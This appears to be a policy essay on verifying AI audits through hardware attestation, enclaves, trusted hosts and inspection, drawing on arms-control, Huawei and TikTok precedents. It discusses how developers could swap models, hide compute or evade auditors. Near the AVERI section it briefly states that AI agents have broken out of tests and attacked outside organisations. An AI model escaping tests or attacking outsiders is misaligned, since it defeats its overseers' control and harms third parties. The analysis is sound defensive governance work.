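Philippe and colleagues propose taking the reference warhead from a missile in active service, chosen by the inspectors. A country is unlikely to keep fake warheads on its missiles just in case an inspector picks one. Inspectors would then have to watch the warhead, or keep it under seal, from the missile to the laboratory, so the proof still depends on physical custody.

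No treaty has yet used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to verify warheads. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would confirm the presence and minimum mass of plutonium, but never put it into routine use. The experiments show that the physics works, but not whether two hostile governments would trust the results in a real treaty inspection.

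### The British centre that examined Huawei

Software inspectors have had more practice. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as a major supplier in 2005. British officials worried that China might use the equipment to spy on the network or shut it down. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances could examine the company's products and source code.

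Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this as self-policing and recommended that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, employ the staff instead. The government left them as Huawei employees, partly because staff from outside the company might get less access to its code and engineers. But it gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments and set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and telecoms companies. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year.

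These arrangements seem to have worked fairly well. The auditors raised no major concerns about independence, and in 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, even though Huawei was paying for the inspections. One product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and insecure. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. But careless code gives any attacker more ways in and makes a deliberate flaw harder to distinguish from a mistake.

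The centre had more trouble confirming that the code it reviewed was the code in Britain's networks. It needed a reproducible build, so that it could compile the reviewed code itself and check that the result matched the binary file Huawei had shipped, a test known as binary equivalence. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this. The company used outdated tools, some of which could produce a different result each time, and kept poor track of which components went into which version.

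The oversight board said in 2018 and again in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, although the centre had by then been examining Huawei's products for most of a decade. A review of the source code would have told the telecoms companies very little if their equipment ran different code. The centre later confirmed that the source code matched several individual builds, but this did not provide general assurance about the equipment already in use.

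The British government never settled the question through inspection. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the government could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned telecoms companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove any they already had.

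An AI auditor would have an easier task in one respect, because weights need no compiling. If the developer serves the same file the auditor examined, the hashes match without any work on the build process. Quantization and the software around the model complicate this, but much less than Huawei's tools did. However, the auditor would find it harder to obtain the file in use. British telecoms companies had Huawei's equipment in their own buildings, and the centre could examine the binary files Huawei had delivered. Customers of a closed model receive only answers, so nobody outside the developer or its cloud company has the served file to compare.

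### Oracle's inspection of TikTok

TikTok planned to avoid the matching problem by having the inspector build the app. American officials feared that the Chinese government could make TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hand over users' data or manipulate what they saw. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a plan for the software company Oracle to store American users' data, review the source code at a guarded site in Maryland, compile the reviewed code and send the finished app to the app stores. Oracle would know that the app matched the reviewed code because it had compiled the app itself.

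The amount of code made inspection difficult. In 2024 the US Justice Department told a court that TikTok's source code ran to about two billion lines, some 40 times as many as Windows, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. The code would keep changing during the review. TikTok had offered the government further safeguards, including a power to shut the app down, but officials said they did not trust ByteDance to comply and lacked the resources to catch it if it didn't. Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

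The sale closed in January 2026. A new joint venture now runs TikTok in the United States, and ByteDance keeps just under 20% of it. Oracle, the venture's "trusted security partner", is responsible for checking that the venture follows the agreed national security terms. Oracle also supports the continuing review of the source code and hosts the recommendation algorithm, which the venture retrains on American users' data.

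Oracle owns 15% of the venture as well. It is therefore inspecting a company that it partly owns and that pays it for computing.

| | Huawei's centre | Oracle at TikTok since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the inspector | Huawei | The joint venture |
| Inspector's stake in the company | Its staff work for Huawei | Oracle owns 15% |
| Who oversees the inspector | A board chaired by a British cybersecurity official | Mainly the venture's board, under terms agreed with the US government |
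| Public record | Seven annual reports from 2015 to 2021 | The venture has promised transparency reports |

Oracle has good reason to keep the Chinese government out, because a scandal would damage its investment and its standing with American officials, but less reason to publish a fault that would embarrass the venture. It may be independent enough for the American government, which wanted protection from ByteDance. A user who wanted to know whether the new owners were manipulating the algorithm would need a different inspector.

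### How the running example would change

Suppose the developer in the running example is American and the auditor works for a foreign government, so neither side accepts the other's courts. They could choose a reference the way arms controllers do. The developer's staff probably use the new model before its release, so the auditor would pick, without warning, one of the servers they are using. Both sides would watch while a jointly approved program calculated the hash of the server's model weights, and the audit enclave would then accept only weights with that hash. To pass off the safer version, the developer would have to make its own engineers use it too, or fake a server in the short time after the auditor's choice. This would not work for a model that nobody had started using, and the developer could still release a different model later.

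The developer could offer several identical servers and let the auditor randomly choose one for the audit and others to take apart. A laboratory could not find a flaw hidden among a chip's billions of transistors, but it would have a much better chance of finding an interposer on the memory, like those that defeated Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Seals on the chosen server would show whether anyone had opened the case during the audit. Together, these checks would protect the attestation against physical tampering, where it is weakest.

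Someone would also have to approve the hashing program, the servers and the seals. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* requires both parties to confirm that any verification equipment meets an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and can perform only its agreed tasks. For an AI audit, each side would need a laboratory it trusts to make these checks, and the laboratories would need a procedure for when one finds a fault and the other disagrees.

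Two allied governments could probably arrange this with existing staff. An American developer and a Chinese inspectorate would each need to examine everything independently, and the developer might have little reason to accept the cost and delay unless its government or access to a large market required it. Britain and Norway were on good terms and used a mock bomb, yet they were still refining their information barrier eight years after they began work in 2007. A developer may release several generations of models in eight years, so the two sides would have to approve equipment and procedures that they could reuse for each new model.

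## Whether institutions can replace attestation

Bank examiners and factory inspectors work without attestation, so perhaps AI auditors could too. The argument for relying on a trusted host instead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers and auditors need justified confidence, not proof.
2. A competent and disinterested host, liable for any breach, can give them that confidence.
3. Attestation itself rests on trusted institutions.
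4. So a host can stand in for attestation.

### Testing the premises

Some security engineers distrust talk of confidence because attacks are deliberate. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly, so past success rates may mean little. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the system's owner doesn't know what attackers plan to do, and so has to judge how likely a successful attack is. No system is completely secure, and "secure enough" is always a judgement about probability, even if nobody can measure it well. This applies to attestation too. Bicakci notes that its strength as evidence depends partly on how up to date the list of approved software is. So no one can be certain that a system is secure, but a developer with more to lose needs more confidence that it is.

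Finding a host with all the right qualities is harder. Cloud companies are competent and can afford to pay damages, but some of them sell competing models or own part of the developer. Universities have little to gain from a breach but could not pay the damages. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A host's competence can also go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

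A host has to guard a machine, run the agreed code and keep secrets, which commercial data centres do every day, so it does not have to be a good auditor. If the host has little money, an insurer could cover part of its liability. The developer and the auditor can look for these qualities in several organisations instead of one.

Attestation does depend on institutions, as the third premise claims, but a chip maker would have more difficulty than a host in cheating on behalf of one developer. A chip maker sells the same processor to thousands of customers and usually doesn't know which of them will use it for an audit, whereas a host knows whose model it is running. Gloria Z replies that attestation only shifts trust to the chip makers unless outsiders can check the hardware, and for the most part they still can't.

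Attestation is only as reliable as whoever built it, but it doesn't follow that a trusted host can replace it. The argument does support the weaker claim that a host can stand in for attestation in some audits. Whether it can in a given audit depends largely on how many people gain access, who has to believe the results, and whether the weights leave the developer.

### Punishment comes too late for stolen weights

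Liability is supposed to make a host careful and to compensate the developer if something goes wrong, but the compensation is unlikely to be adequate. Suppose the theft of a model costs its developer €5 billion, and the host and its insurer can pay €100 million. The developer recovers 2% of its loss, and the thief keeps the model. The payment also doesn't help other people the thief attacks with the model.

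The threat of punishment works best on people who expect to be caught, such as the host's own employees. A foreign intelligence agency has much less to fear from the host's courts. But the agency may need an employee's help, and nuclear thefts suggest it could get that help. *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, a summary by Stanford's CISAC of work by Scott Sagan and Matthew Bunn, reports that insiders stole the material or helped the thieves in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

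These figures cover only thefts, so they do not show how often employees steal. But they suggest that a host should protect the weights from its own guards and administrators as well as from hackers. The danger may be greater with weights than with uranium, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so nobody finds anything missing.

Defenders of hosts can reply that a good host also prevents theft, with locked rooms, isolated networks and rules against working alone. Attestation doesn't help after a leak either, because a thief who breaks into an enclave keeps the weights just as one who bribes a guard does. The objection that leaks are permanent is therefore a reason not to rely on liability, and it doesn't apply when the weights never leave the developer. It also matters less for model substitution, which an auditor can often remedy by repeating the test.

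### Who will believe the result abroad

Suppose a British institute hosts an audit and a Brazilian regulator reads the report. If the report rests on the institute's word, the regulator has to judge whether the institute is competent and honest, and whether the British government influenced it. If the report comes with an attestation, the regulator can check the signature and the hashes without contacting anyone in Britain.

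The record can also be useful much later. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has an accident. Its operator could use an attestation to show a court that the model driving the car had passed an audit. By then, a witness from the host might have forgotten the details or left the organisation.

Institutions can earn recognition abroad, but it takes time. The European Union and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, and the arrangement did not fully cover ordinary human medicines until 2019. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

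Attestation works across borders only if whoever checks it accepts its root of trust, the manufacturer's key on which all the signatures depend. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. Britain or Brazil may accept that, but a rival of the United States probably would not.

The reader also has to know what the attested code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, notes that an attestation of secret code shows that a particular program ran, but not that it has any useful property. The survey describes a remedy in which a language model inspects the code inside an enclave and publishes its findings with the code's hash. A foreign reader would then have to trust the model's judgement. The alternative is to trust an organisation that has read the code, which brings back some of the problem with hosts.

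### More people with access

Each host with a copy of the weights gives thieves another site to attack, and each site needs staff. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because a larger force is more likely to include somebody working with the attackers. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn replied that a larger force can also protect better against insiders, because it has enough people to ensure that nobody handles anything critical alone. American nuclear weapons handlers work under a two-person rule, and Russian guards under a three-person rule.

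A rough calculation shows how much such a rule could help an AI host. Suppose 20 employees can reach the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal them. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 18%

If copying the weights takes two people, there must be at least two willing thieves:

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>19</sup> = 1.7%

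To get around a two-person rule, two dishonest employees would have to find each other and work the same shift. The rule therefore removes most of the risk from dishonest employees, provided that employees don't recruit each other and the computer system enforces the rule.

With attestation, the developer can run the enclave in its own data centre, so no new organisation receives the weights. But the developer then physically controls the machine that is supposed to protect the auditor from it, and enclaves are weak against people who can open the case. Moving the machine to an independent host protects the auditor better but puts the developer's weights at greater risk. Better access rules at either site cannot remove this conflict.

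### Whether attestation makes institutions unnecessary

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade audits of AI agents, treats attestation as necessary for the most trustworthy evidence but not sufficient for a correct audit opinion. It rejects the claim, made by some enthusiasts for attestation, that parties who can check a computation themselves no longer need a trusted institution.

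Someone first has to decide what to audit. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. A developer may have research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An attestation for the public product could be accurate and still reveal nothing about these other systems.

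Gloria Z gives an example of how much a small omission can hide. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. The operator secretly uses 1% of them, which together perform 10<sup>17</sup> a second. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The hidden GPUs would reach it in

10<sup>24</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days

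If a company hid 1% of its GPUs, all the attestations from the other 99% would still be valid. Inspectors might have to count the chips, study the electricity use or talk to employees to find the hidden GPUs.

Designing the checks also takes skill. *Who Audits Whom* mentions a package of guardrails (rules meant to stop an AI system from misbehaving) that shipped with most of the rules not loaded, without any warning. Attestation alone would not have revealed this, because the right software was present; someone had to think to check which rules were active.

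The results then need interpreting. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of 500 prompts. The enclave could sign this figure, but the signature could not show whether 2.4% is acceptable for a product that children use. Because the sample was small, the true rate for similar prompts could easily be between about 1% and 4%. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly asks how to make sure that evaluators inside AI companies get useful results from their access.

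Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. Software in an enclave can refuse to load a model that has no audit result, but it cannot make a developer use the enclave. Only an authority with legal or commercial power over the developer can make it delay a release. Attestation can therefore replace a host's assurances about what a machine did, but the institution still has to do the rest of its work.

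### Arrangements that use both

The most promising arrangements use institutions and attestation for different purposes. Tlaie and Farrell recommend treating technical, physical and legal safeguards as a single toolkit. The table compares four ways to combine them.

| Arrangement | What the institution does | What attestation does | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave in a neutral host's guarded building | Keeps people away from the hardware | Helps to keep the host's administrators out of the memory | The host could open the machine itself |
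| Attested result in a legal filing | Sets the test and punishes false filings | Ties the result to one model | The developer could file the result for the wrong model |
| Assessors inside the company, with hashed models | Chooses what to examine and questions staff | Helps to show whether the released model is the one they examined | The company can end the assessment |
| Split keys that open only in an attested enclave | Requires several holders to agree | Shows each holder which code will receive the key | An attacker could break the enclave while the model runs |

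*Position* (2026), which argues that behavioural tests cannot support many of the safety claims regulators want, proposes a version of the legal filing. By 2028, a developer's submission under the EU's AI Act could include a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit in an enclave. The certificate would give the enclave's hash and two results from inside the model: how well a classifier detected some property from the activations, and how much the model's behaviour changed when the auditor disabled certain parts.

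This would give the regulator a precise claim to check, backed by the law's penalties for misleading information. But 72 hours seems optimistic if it includes reviewing the code, which took most of the time in OpenMined's trial. The regulator would also have to decide in advance what results were good enough.

Assessors inside the company can examine things that an enclave cannot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers begin hosting such assessors immediately. They would examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the goals the company intended. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

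None of this requires enclaves, and it could give outsiders a much broader view of risk than a single attested test. But the assessors would still struggle to prove to anyone else which model they had examined. The developer could address this with little extra work by hashing each model in front of the assessors and serving the released model from an enclave that reports the model's hash.

### When one failure is enough

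Combining two safeguards can either reduce or increase the risk of a leak, depending on how they fit together. Suppose that in a given year an enclave has a 5% chance of failing, and a host's guards and staff checks have a 2% chance. Both figures are invented for illustration. If the failures are independent and either one is enough for a thief, the chance of a leak is

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 6.9%

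If the thief needs both to fail, the chance is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

If the developer keeps one copy of the weights in an enclave on a rented server and another, unencrypted, in an institute's guarded room, a thief needs to defeat only one of the two safeguards and can choose the easier one. If the only copy is in an enclave inside the guarded room, with no outside connection, the thief has to get past the guards and also defeat the enclave. The risk differs by a factor of almost 70 between the two arrangements, even though the safeguards are equally good in both.

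Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. If two such enclaves each have an independent 5% chance of failing, and a reader requires their results to agree, the chance of a forged result is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights is 9.75%.

### Why the multiplication can mislead

The 0.1% figure assumes that the enclave and the guards fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that a single shared cause may make several components fail, which defeats the purpose of having more than one. In an audit, the shared cause might be a corrupt manager who controls both the door and the enclave's software updates, or a government that can give orders to both the host and the chip maker.

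Suppose that the total risks stay at 5% for the enclave and 2% for the guards, but there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats both. The remaining failures are independent. The chance that both safeguards fail is now

0.01 + (0.04 × 0.01) / 0.99 = 1.0%

| | All failures independent | 1% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Either failure causes a leak | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Both must fail to cause a leak | 0.1% | 1.0% |

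The shared cause makes a leak about ten times as likely when both safeguards must fail. It slightly reduces the risk when either failure alone is enough, because some failures now happen together instead of separately.

Engineers have met this problem in other fields. Littlewood and Strigini observe that if two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same use only once in a million. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams had strongly correlated failures. The combinations were still much more reliable, on average, than a single program. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that when it assesses a fault at a power plant, the potential for shared failures is often a substantial part of the risk.

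*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the same problem in AI safety. If the techniques in a layered defence fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities can give a chance of total failure as low as one in ten billion. That figure would be far too low if the techniques shared a weakness.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer of defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Enclaves and guards complement each other well in this way. An enclave can protect the weights from an administrator who logs in remotely, and guards can stop someone from attaching a device to the memory. But guards do not help against a software-only attack on the enclave, which is one reason to keep the machine off the network.

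The calculation also depends on whom the parties fear. If they fear the host, the host's guards offer no protection, and the chance of a leak rises from 0.1% to at least the enclave's own 5%. It could be much higher, since the host has time and physical access, so the developer should not let the same organisation control the building, the enclave's software and the approval of updates.

### AVERI's audit levels

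Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, part of AVERI's AI auditing programme, give a rule for deciding when this extra effort is worthwhile. The cost given for each level is a rough estimate from January 2026.

| Level | Approximate cost | What it could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
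| 2, moderate | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring or hardware, or collusion among several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat, or unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

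Brundage and colleagues argue that the level should rise with the harm a mistaken audit could cause and with the company's incentive to cut corners. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best available.

In AVERI's scheme, hardware attestation becomes part of the method only at level 4. Level 3 includes cryptographic records of how the company used its computers, but a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. The scheme therefore lets institutions do without attestation in ordinary audits, but not where a determined, well-resourced cheat could do great harm.

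Even at level 4, attestation doesn't replace institutions. The audit teams would have no shared dependencies, so a single corrupt official or faulty tool would be less likely to defeat them all. They would also take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably also have to enforce the rules and provide secret information.

They had agreements between the United States and China in mind, but thought domestic regulators might also need level 4 if AI became dangerous enough. The case for that has since become stronger, because AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations.

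### A domestic regulator

A domestic regulator comes closest to not needing attestation. The developer can keep the weights, so the audit creates no extra copy. If the law gives the regulator sufficient powers, substituting a different model is also hard to hide and expensive if discovered.

This should be enough for most audits at levels 1 and 2. The regulator could also require the developer to hash each model and keep a sealed copy for retesting, which would cost little. The regulator should also require attestation if a false result could lead to a disaster, or if the developer would gain much more from cheating than it could lose in fines. If the test questions are state secrets, a classified government host may be the better choice.

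### A foreign safety institute

A foreign institute has weaker legal powers and may need permission from the developer's government. Sending it the weights would add a site to attack and would probably alarm that government. Suppose the developer's site has a 2% annual risk of a leak, and the institute protects its copy with an enclave in a guarded room, with the 1.0% risk calculated above. If the sites' risks are independent, the total is

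1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.0%

Remote access to an enclave in the developer's country avoids the second copy. The institute can check for itself which code ran, and its government can check the record later. Britain already relies on American chips for much of its public computing, so it could probably accept an American manufacturer's signature. The machine would be better kept in an independent data centre than on the developer's premises, although the developer would then have to trust the data centre's guards.

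Attestation would be more valuable here than in a domestic audit because the institute cannot easily search the developer's offices. But it would not have prevented the 17-day hold on British testing in September 2026. Britain would have needed an agreement with the American government as well as the companies to prevent that.

### A university team

A university team usually has neither legal powers nor the money to compensate a developer for stolen weights. Its laboratory may also be easy to break into. If the developer had a 2% annual risk of a leak and the university a 10% risk, giving the university a copy would raise the total risk to 11.8%, and the developer would be right to refuse.

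The team may not need a copy. To measure whether a model treats two groups differently, it can send more queries through an ordinary API, as Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests. If it needs activations, the developer or a cloud company could run the team's code and return only the results. Both sides might accept the host's word, because researchers studying an ordinary form of bias have less reason to fear elaborate deception than a regulator deciding whether to allow a release.

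Attestation becomes more useful if the team has private test questions or expects others to doubt its findings. A signed record would let another university confirm that the published figures came from the stated test and model. Cost may be the main obstacle. Even a level 1 audit could use up a whole research grant, and reviewing code for an enclave would add to the cost. A shared service could spread that expense over many teams by reusing approved tests.

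### Two rival states

Two rival states probably have no court or host that both trust. If one of them hosts the audit, its guards protect the machine from outsiders but not from their own government, which can attack the hardware for as long as it likes. An attestation from a chip maker in one of the two countries would do little to reassure the other, so neither a host nor present-day attestation would be enough alone.

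*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how enclaves could show that a state had trained, tested and deployed the same model. An enclave would hash the weights when the model was tested and again when it was deployed. Inspectors would also rerun parts of the training and compare the result with those weights, which would make it much harder for the state to submit a safer model for testing in place of the real one. The paper estimated in June 2025 that the technology would be ready in one to four years, but left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

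Physical inspection is available sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it feasible now and says it has the strongest precedent in other verification regimes. But inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't watch every machine continuously. The two states would therefore need both regular inspections and attestation. They would also need hardware that both had examined, chosen at random as arms inspectors choose information barriers.

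The two states could start with claims that need less trust. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and seal its unused network ports before either state had to expose a model or a secret test. If the states could not agree on these steps, a more secure enclave would be unlikely to persuade them to go further.
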